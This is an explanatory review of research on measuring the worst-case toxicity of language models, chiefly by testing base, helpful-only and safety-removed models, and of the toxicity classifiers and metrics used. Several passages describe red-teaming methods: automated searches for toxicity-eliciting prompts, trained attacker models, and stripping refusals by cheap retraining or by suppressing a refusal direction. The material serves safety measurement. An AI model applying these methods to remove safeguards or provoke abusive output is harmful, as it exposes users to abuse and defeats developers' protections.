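# Estimating the worst-case toxicity of language models by testing models without safety tuning

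## What is an unaligned model, and why test one for toxicity?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. Because the web contains a good deal of abuse, some of the model's output is abusive too, which is usually called toxicity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), whose test prompts are still a common benchmark, uses a definition from a commercial moderation tool, in which a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition covers threats and hate speech but not politely worded instructions for building a bomb.

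Developers give most models further training, called safety tuning, that teaches them to avoid or refuse harmful output. An unaligned model is one without working safety tuning, either because it never had any or because someone undid it. Few companies would release one to customers, but testing one is useful to researchers because a well-tuned model produces toxic text so rarely that a test of ordinary size may find none, which makes it hard to learn what causes it.

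### How a language model produces text

A model works in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text (the prompt), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is finished. Suppose the prompt ends in "my neighbour is a", and the model assigns 4% to "teacher" and 0.5% to some insult. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the insult never appears. If it instead draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities (sampling), the insult appears about once in 200 tries, and the model then bases the probabilities of all later tokens on text that contains the insult.

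The probability that a model outputs x₁ … x_T in response to a prompt c is the product p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1}). So each prompt has a distribution of outputs, and a tester sees a few draws from it. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 outputs for each prompt. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) built an automatic search for prompts that bring on toxic replies. They chose sampling over greedy decoding because it gives more varied replies to the same prompt.

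*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful output a test can miss when it checks only one output per request. The study did not test toxicity. It gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling. An automatic judge marked Llama-3.1-8B's greedy output harmful on 1.6% of the requests, but found at least one harmful output among the 10,000 samples for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with greedy decoding but reached 63.9% with sampling, so the greedy test missed a difference between the two models.

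Harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flagged probably explain a small part of that rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 5,000 would make about two such errors in 10,000 samples, enough to flag most requests for every model. But after 10,000 samples, the judge had flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

### Pretraining and safety tuning

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust it to predict them better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text in the style in which it began, whether the text is a recipe or a comment thread full of insults. Gehman and colleagues found toxic material in the web text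 used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They also ran five base models with no prompt except a marker for the start of a text. Within 100 outputs, each model could be expected to produce at least one that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Post-training turns the base model into something more useful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The team trained a second model on these choices to score replies, then trained the first model to produce replies that scored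 highly. Because the two sets of choices were separate, the team could also train models without the harmlessness set, and these models were "far easier to red-team".

Safety tuning lowers the probability that a model produces an insult after a given prompt, often by a large amount, but under plain sampling every token still has a nonzero probability.

Tuning is also only one of a product's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other parts. Some systems include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and different safeguards. A test of the weights alone doesn't account for what the filters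 would have blocked.

### Three kinds of unaligned model

A base model such as GPT-2 treats a request as text to continue. If someone asks it for an insulting note to a neighbour, it may write the note, or it may continue with a forum reply that scolds the person who asked. A prompt can make a base model behave more like a safety-tuned one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) got plain language models to hold a dialogue by putting one example conversation before the user's words. With fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, toxicity fell, especially in larger models. A tester who gives a base model a friendly prompt may therefore add a safety measure without meaning to.

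Base models have not been taught to refuse, but some were trained on data that developers had already filtered for safety. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If someone asks it for the insulting note, it writes one. Developers often have such a model as a by-product. For example, *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers used purely helpful assistants as the starting point for training harmless ones. A current example is the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as having no safeguards and used in a test of automated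 influence campaigns.

Helpful-only models also make it easier to isolate the effect of safety training than base models do. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are less toxic than their base models, but the tuned models were trained both to follow instructions and, typically, to avoid harmful output, so either kind of training could explain the difference. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) compares models trained only on helpfulness data with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The second group scored lower on toxicity, and the harmlessness data is the obvious explanation.

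The remaining kind, the safety-removed model, is a safety-tuned model whose tuning someone has undone. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts until it refused almost none of them. They call the result "helpful-only" as well, which can be confusing because this model had learned to refuse before they trained it not to, and traces of the earlier tuning may remain.

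Models with their safety tuning removed are common outside laboratories. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original "uncensored" models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Some makers retrain the model. Others suppress the direction in its internal activity that is associated with refusing. A tool called Heretic reduced this second method to a single command in late 2025, and output then rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338. The counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the repositories, and they don't measure how toxic the models are. They do show that when a model's weights can be downloaded, people run versions of it without safety tuning.

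These differences affect how to test a model for toxicity. The natural test for a base model is to give it the first half of a sentence and see whether it continues with toxic text. For a helpful-only or safety-removed model, the natural test is a request, and a toxic response may mean only that the model complied. Equal scores on the two tests would therefore describe rather different behaviour.

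### The target and the writer of the prompts

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that cause bad output, and the target is the model under test. Bai and colleagues had people write the inputs, but much recent work uses another language model to write them. An unaligned model can therefore be either the target or the model that writes the inputs, and "we used an uncensored model" may refer to either.

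Corbo and colleagues used an unaligned model, an uncensored version of Vicuna, only to rephrase prompts. Their system has a model rephrase a question in several ways, sends each version to the target model, and keeps the one that draws the most toxic reply. The targets were four safety-tuned models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Prompts rephrased by the uncensored Vicuna led to significantly higher toxicity scores than prompts the targets rephrased for themselves. These scores measure the toxicity of the safety-tuned targets, not of the unaligned model.

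*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reversed the roles. The target was a fixed base model, Llama-3.1 8B, and a second copy was trained to write passages that would lead it into unsafe text. The share of the target's continuations classified as unsafe rose from 2.6% with an untrained writer to 39.0% with the trained one, though the safety classifier covers more than toxicity. This result does describe an unaligned model, but one under attack by a writer trained for the purpose.

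*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) states that most red-teaming frameworks rely on outside agents or separate unaligned models. But the model that writes the attacks doesn't have to be unaligned. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), researchers turned an ordinary safety-trained model into an effective attacker. From here on, "testing an unaligned model" means that the unaligned model is the target of the attacks.

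### Three uses of an unaligned target

The most common reason to test an unaligned model is that it produces toxic output often enough to measure. If a safety-tuned model gives a toxic output to some prompt once in 10,000 tries, then 25 samples will contain one about 0.25% of the time, and collecting a hundred would take around a million samples for that prompt, which makes comparing thousands of prompts impractical. The same comparison takes far fewer samples on a base model. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which tests a method for making output less toxic, gives this reason for running its experiments on pretrained models, which are more likely to produce toxic language when provoked because they lack safety alignment. An unaligned model is used much like a laboratory animal bred to develop a disease, and it is similarly uncertain whether the findings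 carry over to aligned models.

A more ambitious use treats the unaligned model as a stand-in for the worst a safety-tuned model could do if its safeguards failed. Wallace and colleagues argue that measuring how often a downloadable model refuses has a key flaw because a determined attacker can retrain it, so the developer should retrain it first and measure the result. They also used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3, a model without downloadable weights, as a proxy for the most someone could get out of o3 by tricking it. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Language Model Unalignment*, removed ChatGPT's refusals with 100 training examples, for under two dollars, and present the method as a way to expose harms that safety training had left in place. Yet they also say that a good probe must not alter the system it examines. Retraining plainly does alter the model, and the dispute is over whether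 it only uncovers what was already there. Neither team measured toxicity. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity, and Bhardwaj and Poria tested harmful questions and social bias.

In the third use, samples from an unaligned model help estimate the safety-tuned model's rate of bad output, not the unaligned model's own. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a safety-tuned model gives a harmful output to a particular prompt, which may be one in 10,000 or less. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity, drew samples from that version, and weighted each sample by how likely the original model was to produce the same text. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It too has been used for harmful requests and for faults such as flattery and made-up facts, rather than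 for toxicity. Small probabilities matter because a service with a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output a day even at a rate of one per million queries.

How much this kind of testing can show depends on two questions. The first is whether a prompt's toxicity predicts the toxicity of the output. If it does, a developer can find most of the danger by testing hostile prompts, and an input filter would remove much of it. If harmless-looking prompts also produce abusive outputs, the developer has to search a far larger set of prompts. The second question is whether toxicity measured on an unaligned model predicts the toxicity of a deployed one, which has tuning, developer instructions and filters. Safety tuning might eliminate a pattern found in a base model, or the pattern might survive at a thousandth of the rate, and we cannot determine which by testing the base model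 alone.

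## How is toxicity scored, and what does "worst case" mean?

To find out whether toxic prompts lead to toxic outputs, researchers need a toxicity score for each prompt and output. Generating 25 outputs for each of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts gives 2.5 million outputs per model, too many for people to read. Researchers therefore use a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. For years the usual choice was Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026.

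### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw built Perspective mainly to help websites moderate comments. People labelled comments as toxic or not, and Jigsaw trained a neural network to predict the labels. The version that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020 was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It had an AUC of 0.97, which means it would score a toxic comment higher than a harmless one about 97% of the time.

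Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's definition of toxicity, which is what Perspective's main score measures. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six other scores, for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. A text can score highly on several of them at once, but most studies of language models use only the main score.

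That score is the probability that a reader will perceive the comment as toxic, according to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub. Researchers usually count text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher, while most of Perspective's customers use a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9, according to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*.

The score therefore measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) stress in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 is not more severe than one scoring 0.5. A mild insult containing a swearword can score higher than a vicious remark in polite language. This matters a lot for worst-case testing, because the highest-scoring output may not be the nastiest.

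The score may also be unreliable as a probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrated it, adjusting the scores so that about 70% of comments scoring 0.7 are toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw did this on a set in which half the comments were toxic. In that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 4% of a model's outputs are toxic, but the outputs otherwise resemble those comments, harmless outputs are 24 times as common as toxic ones and the odds fall to 9 to 24. Only about 27% of the outputs scoring 0.9 would then be toxic.

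Perspective also scores each text in isolation, without considering the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult near the end of a long reply could therefore go uncounted. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts in 17 languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs averaged 524 characters. Gehman and colleagues cut each output off after 20 tokens, but Welbl and colleagues note that such a cut can fall in the middle of a harmless word and leave a rude one.

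### Detoxify, Llama Guard and language models as judges

Detoxify is a free classifier that researchers can download and keep, so they can get the same scores years later. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) used it to score outputs of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, then rescored one set with Perspective and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions, released by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it counts swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

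Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model that classifies the safety risks in a prompt and a response. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) uses the third version, which labels text as safe or unsafe and lists the categories it violates, such as violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and breaches of privacy. The study calls the share of unsafe outputs a toxicity rate, but polite instructions for stalking someone could raise that rate while scoring close to zero on Perspective.

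Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with the first version of Llama Guard on the English outputs of all their models and found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores. They then read the texts on which the tools differed most. Perspective was better at detecting explicit toxicity, hate speech and derogatory language, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe text and kinds of harm that Perspective doesn't cover. Llama Guard alone is therefore a poor substitute for Perspective in a test of abusive language, because a model with low Llama Guard scores may still produce rude text.

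The newer alternative is to ask a general language model for a rating. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared eight such models with human labels on social media posts. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) had language models rate posts from 1 to 5 because Perspective and Detoxify give the likelihood that a post is toxic, not its severity. Measuring severity is an advantage when estimating worst-case toxicity.

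The choice of judge matters, however. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models detect toxicity consistently better than their base versions, so an unaligned model that is a useful target may be a bad judge. *Optimus* (2025) used the refusals of a safety-tuned model, Llama 2 Chat, as a signal that a text was toxic. The resulting classifiers reached an average F1 of 90.3%, against 70% for Perspective. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags.)

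### Known errors

The best-known fault of these classifiers is that they overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. As an example of what a naively trained model does, a slide from Jigsaw shows a score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that in Perspective's training data, raters had labelled most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender as toxic, so the network learned to treat the terms themselves as evidence of toxicity.

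Hartmann and colleagues collect many related findings about Perspective. It overrates the toxicity of African-American English and of slurs that a group has reclaimed, and it misses hatred that can only be recognized with background knowledge. It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

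These faults could distort any study of prompts and outputs. If a prompt mentions gay people, the model will probably stay on the subject, and the mentions can raise the toxicity scores of both texts. The scores would then be correlated even if neither text was rude.

Machine-written text is also harder to score, since Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments by people. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. They agreed with it on 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation with their judgments fell from 0.83 to 0.65. These samples are small, but an error rate of one in five is large when a study then selects the highest scores.

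### Silent updates and the closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives Perspective's closing date and says that the company will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. When Perspective is used both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model, its errors are hard to see, because a model trained on text that passed Perspective's filter will tend to get good scores from Perspective.

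Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time without always telling users, so identical text could get different scores in different years. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did, and 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic prompts roughly halved.

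The team also rescored old outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. The score of OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell enough to move it from 35th place to 23rd. One paper had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for its method of making GPT-2 less toxic. Rescoring lowered that to 23.6%, only months after a conference had accepted the paper. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with another method's old ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's changes to its scoring tool.

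After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to fix such comparisons by rescoring everything with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which provide a fixed reference for those texts but can't be used to score a new model's output. To compare a 2027 model with GPT-2, researchers will have to run another classifier on both models' outputs, which is possible only if the team that tested GPT-2 published the outputs. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and clear version numbers.

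### Three ways to summarise the scores

A test usually takes a set of prompts P and draws K outputs for each. Write s(p, i) for the toxicity score of output i to prompt p. The three common measures are:

- Average toxicity = (1/|P|) Σₚ (1/K) Σᵢ s(p, i)
- Expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) Σₚ maxᵢ s(p, i)
- Toxicity probability = (1/|P|) Σₚ 1[maxᵢ s(p, i) ≥ 0.5]

The bracket in the last formula equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic output.

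Suppose a test samples four outputs for each of two prompts. The first prompt's outputs score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and the second prompt's outputs all score 0.3. Both prompts average 0.3, so average toxicity is 0.3, which doesn't show that one output was abusive. The highest scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so expected maximum toxicity is their mean, 0.55. Toxicity probability is 50% because one of the two prompts produced a toxic output. It would still be 50% if all four of the first prompt's outputs had scored 0.8, so it doesn't measure how often a prompt produces toxic outputs.

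Sampling more outputs per prompt leaves average toxicity about the same, but it can raise the maximum and cannot lower it. Maximum scores are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of outputs per prompt (K). Gehman and colleagues used 25, Jain and colleagues used 10, and HELM used 5.

The chance of seeing at least one toxic output rises quickly with the number of outputs sampled, K. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, had the smallest GPT-2 write one continuation for each of a set of non-toxic prompts, and about 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. If every output independently had that chance of being toxic, the chance that K outputs are all harmless would be (1 − 0.042)^K, and the chance of at least one toxic output would be 1 minus that, which is about 35% for K = 10, 66% for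 K = 25 and 99% for K = 100.

Real prompts differ in how likely they are to produce toxic outputs, and this makes the true figure lower. After a prompt's first toxic output, further ones add nothing to the toxicity probability, so risk concentrated in a few prompts adds little to it. The table shows three ways the same 4.2% could arise.

| How the 4.2% arises | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
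| Every prompt has a 4.2% risk per output | 35% | 66% | 99% |
| Half the prompts have an 8.4% risk, the rest none | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| A tenth of the prompts have a 42% risk, the rest none | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts with K = 25, well short of the 66% that the simple formula predicts. Changes to Perspective in the years between the two studies probably don't explain the gap. The older version gave higher scores, so it would have rated more than 4.2% of single outputs toxic, which would have raised the formula's prediction above 66%.

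The formula does fit when there is only one prompt. Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 unprompted outputs from each of five base models. For each model, they drew n of these outputs at random, recorded the highest score, and averaged that maximum over 1,000 repetitions. For GPT-2, the expected maximum was 0.44 with 25 outputs and 0.65 with 100. For most of the five models, it passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs.

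GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25, which implies a rate of about 1.6% per output. At that rate, the chance of at least one toxic output in 100 is about 80%. So the same model, without any provocation, can look fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how many outputs the tester samples.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Pozzobon and colleagues describe expected maximum toxicity as capturing the worst-case scenario. It does so for repeated outputs to one prompt, by taking the highest toxicity score among K replies. But it then averages these maximums over prompts, so a rare prompt with a very high maximum barely changes the result. If one prompt in a thousand has a maximum of 1.0 and the rest have 0.2, the average is 0.2008.

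The worst case over all prompts is set by the prompt that produces the most toxic output. A tester can look for it by taking the highest score in the whole test, as *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* does. That study also reports the mean of the 50 most toxic outputs, which is affected less by a single odd score. Both figures tend to rise with the size of the test. The tester can instead search for prompts that produce more toxic outputs, as in red-teaming. Either way, the result is a lower bound because an untried prompt may be worse, and forecasting what untried prompts would do takes additional assumptions.

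The worst case over changes to the model is the highest toxicity someone could produce by retraining it or suppressing its refusals, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss to measure other harms. The prompts can stay the same while the weights change.

None of the three means much without a limit. With enough tries, any model that samples its tokens will eventually produce any insult. A tester who can use any prompt can ask a model to repeat a slur word for word, and one who can retrain the model freely could probably make even the least toxic model abusive with a few thousand examples. A worst-case figure is therefore useful only alongside the number of samples, the kinds of prompts and the changes to the model that the tester allowed, and two figures with different limits can't be compared directly.

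### Why the highest scores need human checks

Taking the maximum selects whichever output the classifier rated highest, even if that rating is a mistake. Suppose a model never produces anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its outputs. These errors would barely raise the average toxicity, but the measured toxicity probability would be 22% with K = 25 and 63% with K = 100.

The problem is worst for the safest models. If 4% of a base model's outputs are toxic and the same classifier catches them all, about four in five of its flags are correct. For a safety-tuned model that produces one toxic output in 10,000, about one flag in a hundred is correct. This is another reason to test unaligned models, where a high score is much more likely to indicate an output that is actually toxic.

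Welbl and colleagues made a language model less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its output and steering it as it wrote. They then had at least three people rate each sample from each version, and included extra samples from the top of Perspective's range. For the original model, people were more likely to call text toxic if it had a higher score. After strong detoxification, people often disagreed that the remaining high-scoring text was toxic, so lowering the score further would have done little to reduce toxicity.

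*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a statistical correction that combines human and machine scores to limit the most toxic outputs. In its experiments on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, though, Detoxify's scores stood in for human ratings, and a copy of Detoxify retrained on biased data provided the machine scores. The experiments therefore show how the correction behaves when two sets of scores diverge, but they don't measure how far Detoxify's scores diverge from people's.

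Human ratings are an imperfect standard too, because raters often disagree. Agreement among Welbl and colleagues' raters was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that its changes, including fitting a classifier to individual readers, raised accuracy per individual by 86%. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people find toxic, not just from carelessness.

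Human checks are even more important for a search than for a sample, because a search keeps whatever raises the score. EvoTox, the search system that Corbo and colleagues built, runs for ten rounds with five new prompts in each, and uses Perspective to choose which prompt to keep. If Perspective scores a harmless phrase too high, the search can converge on that phrase.

Corbo and colleagues therefore asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate 60 replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Half the replies were to the original questions, and half were to prompts from the last round of the search. Fifteen experts rated one set of 30 replies, and the other 15 rated the rest. Replies to the original questions averaged 1.6, and replies to the last-round prompts averaged 4.5. Agreement among the experts was moderate, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.43.

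So the search had found real toxicity, but the ratings also suggest that Perspective can score toxic replies too low. In preliminary runs, scores levelled off at an average of about 0.35, even though EvoTox takes the highest of Perspective's six category scores. A reply with that score would count as harmless under the usual threshold of 0.5, while the experts rated the average evolved reply between "very" and "extremely" toxic. The comparison is loose because the experts did not necessarily read the preliminary replies, and all of them were Western European. They also rated a random sample of evolved replies from the last round, not the highest-scoring ones, so their ratings don't show how many of the most extreme scores were mistakes.

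## Do toxic prompts predict toxic outputs in models without safety tuning?

Toxic prompts predict toxic outputs on average, though almost all the evidence comes from base models. Several teams have independently found that a base model is much more likely to produce abuse when it continues an abusive text than when it continues a recipe. But the toxicity of a single prompt is a poor predictor of the toxicity of its outputs. Some toxic prompts lead only to harmless continuations, and many harmless-looking prompts produce at least one toxic output if the tester samples often enough.

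### Half-sentences from the web

Gehman and colleagues wanted prompts that people had really written, so they took sentences from an open-source copy of GPT-2's training data, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, so they scored the sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in two, used the first half as the prompt, and scored each half separately. This produced 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about 12 tokens.

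They then drew 25 outputs for each prompt from five base models. GPT-1 was trained on books, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely on web text. The other two were versions of CTRL, which takes a code that sets the kind of text it writes. One used the code for web text and the other used the code for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
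| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Toxic prompts led to higher toxicity scores in every model, but the results for toxic and non-toxic prompts overlapped a lot. GPT-2 produced no toxic output in 25 tries for 12% of the toxic prompts, and at least one for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. The highest score among each prompt's outputs averaged 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.51 for non-toxic ones, with standard deviations of about 0.2. If these maximums were normally distributed, a randomly chosen non-toxic prompt would have a higher maximum than a randomly chosen toxic one about one time in five.

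However, many of the non-toxic prompts were the beginnings of toxic sentences. About 50,000 of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, over a third, came from toxic sentences. A good text predictor should often continue these prompts with something toxic. The 48% is therefore probably higher than it would be for ordinary harmless text, though this is an inference from how the team built the set.

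Developers of later base models reused the prompts and found the same pattern. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of the Google model's continuations closely follows that of the prompts. *GLM-130B* (2022) found that toxicity rose with the prompt's toxicity in both GLM-130B and GPT-3. In *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023), toxicity scores for continuations by the multilingual model BLOOM are low after mild prompts and rise sharply as the prompts become more toxic.

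### Sixty-two models in 17 languages

Jain and colleagues quantified the relation between prompt and output toxicity. They collected over 100 million web documents and scored them with Perspective. In each of 17 languages, they took 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each document in half to make a prompt. Because they balanced the toxicity of whole documents, the toxicity of the prompts is less evenly distributed. Nine languages had too few toxic documents, so the team added machine translations, which make up about 17% of the 425,000 prompts. The prompts average roughly 400 tokens, far longer than those of 2020.

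The team tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, though they tested many models in only some of the languages. Some were base models, some had been trained to follow instructions, and others had gone through preference tuning, which trains a model on choices between possible replies. The team generated 10 outputs of up to 512 tokens for each prompt. Base models had the highest average toxicity, at 0.28, and the toxicity of their outputs tracked the toxicity of the prompts most closely.

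| Type of model | Correlation between prompt and output toxicity | Share of variance accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.65 | 42% |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 19% |
| Preference-tuned | 0.49 | 24% |
| All models | 0.49 | 24% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that output scores rise in an exact straight line with prompt scores, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. The share of variance in the right-hand column is the correlation squared (0.65² ≈ 0.42). Without any information about the prompts, the best guess for each output's score is the overall average. Using the prompt scores and the best straight line to guess instead cuts the average squared error by 42%.

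Knowing a prompt's toxicity reduces the typical error in guessing the output's toxicity by only about a quarter (√(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.76), for example from 0.25 to 0.19. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the more toxic of two random prompts would get the more toxic output about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and colleagues also found outputs across the whole toxicity range whatever the prompt's score.

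The other 58% of the variance comes from factors that the prompt's score leaves out, including chance in the sampling of tokens. The team didn't average each prompt's outputs before computing the correlation, so a prompt's score probably predicts the average toxicity of its outputs better than 0.65 suggests. The choice of model matters too. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that breaks off after 'led by a "band of merry Trump-'. In 100 runs each, this same prompt led to 27 toxic outputs from LLaMA and 3 from OLMo, another open model, so the prompt's toxicity can't explain the difference.

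Jain and colleagues found that the correlation between prompt and output toxicity varied widely across model families. It was 0.71 for Pythia, a family of base models, and 0.30 for Qwen, whose tested version was a chat model. It was 0.68 for Archangel, a set of Llama models trained with preference tuning, so preference tuning alone doesn't eliminate the correlation.

The correlation was about 0.60 in English, Czech and Hindi, but 0.38 in Swedish and 0.36 in Russian and Chinese. The team suggests that models match the prompt in English because they follow instructions well there, and in Czech and Hindi because they follow instructions badly and behave more like base models. Since this explanation attributes high correlations to both good and bad instruction-following, it does little to explain why the correlation is lower in Russian or Swedish.

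### Newer models and a GPT-2 replication

The gap looks much wider in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026), which also scored outputs with Perspective. The table shows the paper's toxicity probabilities for the five models it doesn't list as instruction-tuned.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
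| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral had lower figures, 63% and 79% on toxic prompts and under 5% on non-toxic ones.

These percentages seem to be the share of prompts, or of outputs, that reached the toxic threshold. The study describes them as average toxicity scores, but Llama's figure on toxic prompts is 98.8% while its expected maximum toxicity is 0.84, and an average score can't exceed the average of the maximums. The methods section doesn't give the number of outputs per prompt, so the 98% can't be compared directly with GPT-2's 88% in 2020.

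The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. They come from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark. The study calls the two sets "toxic-eliciting" and "non-toxic-eliciting", which suggests that the benchmark's makers sorted prompts by the output they elicit. One prompt that the study lists as toxic, "One of the gimmick account's owners tweeted", contains no abuse.

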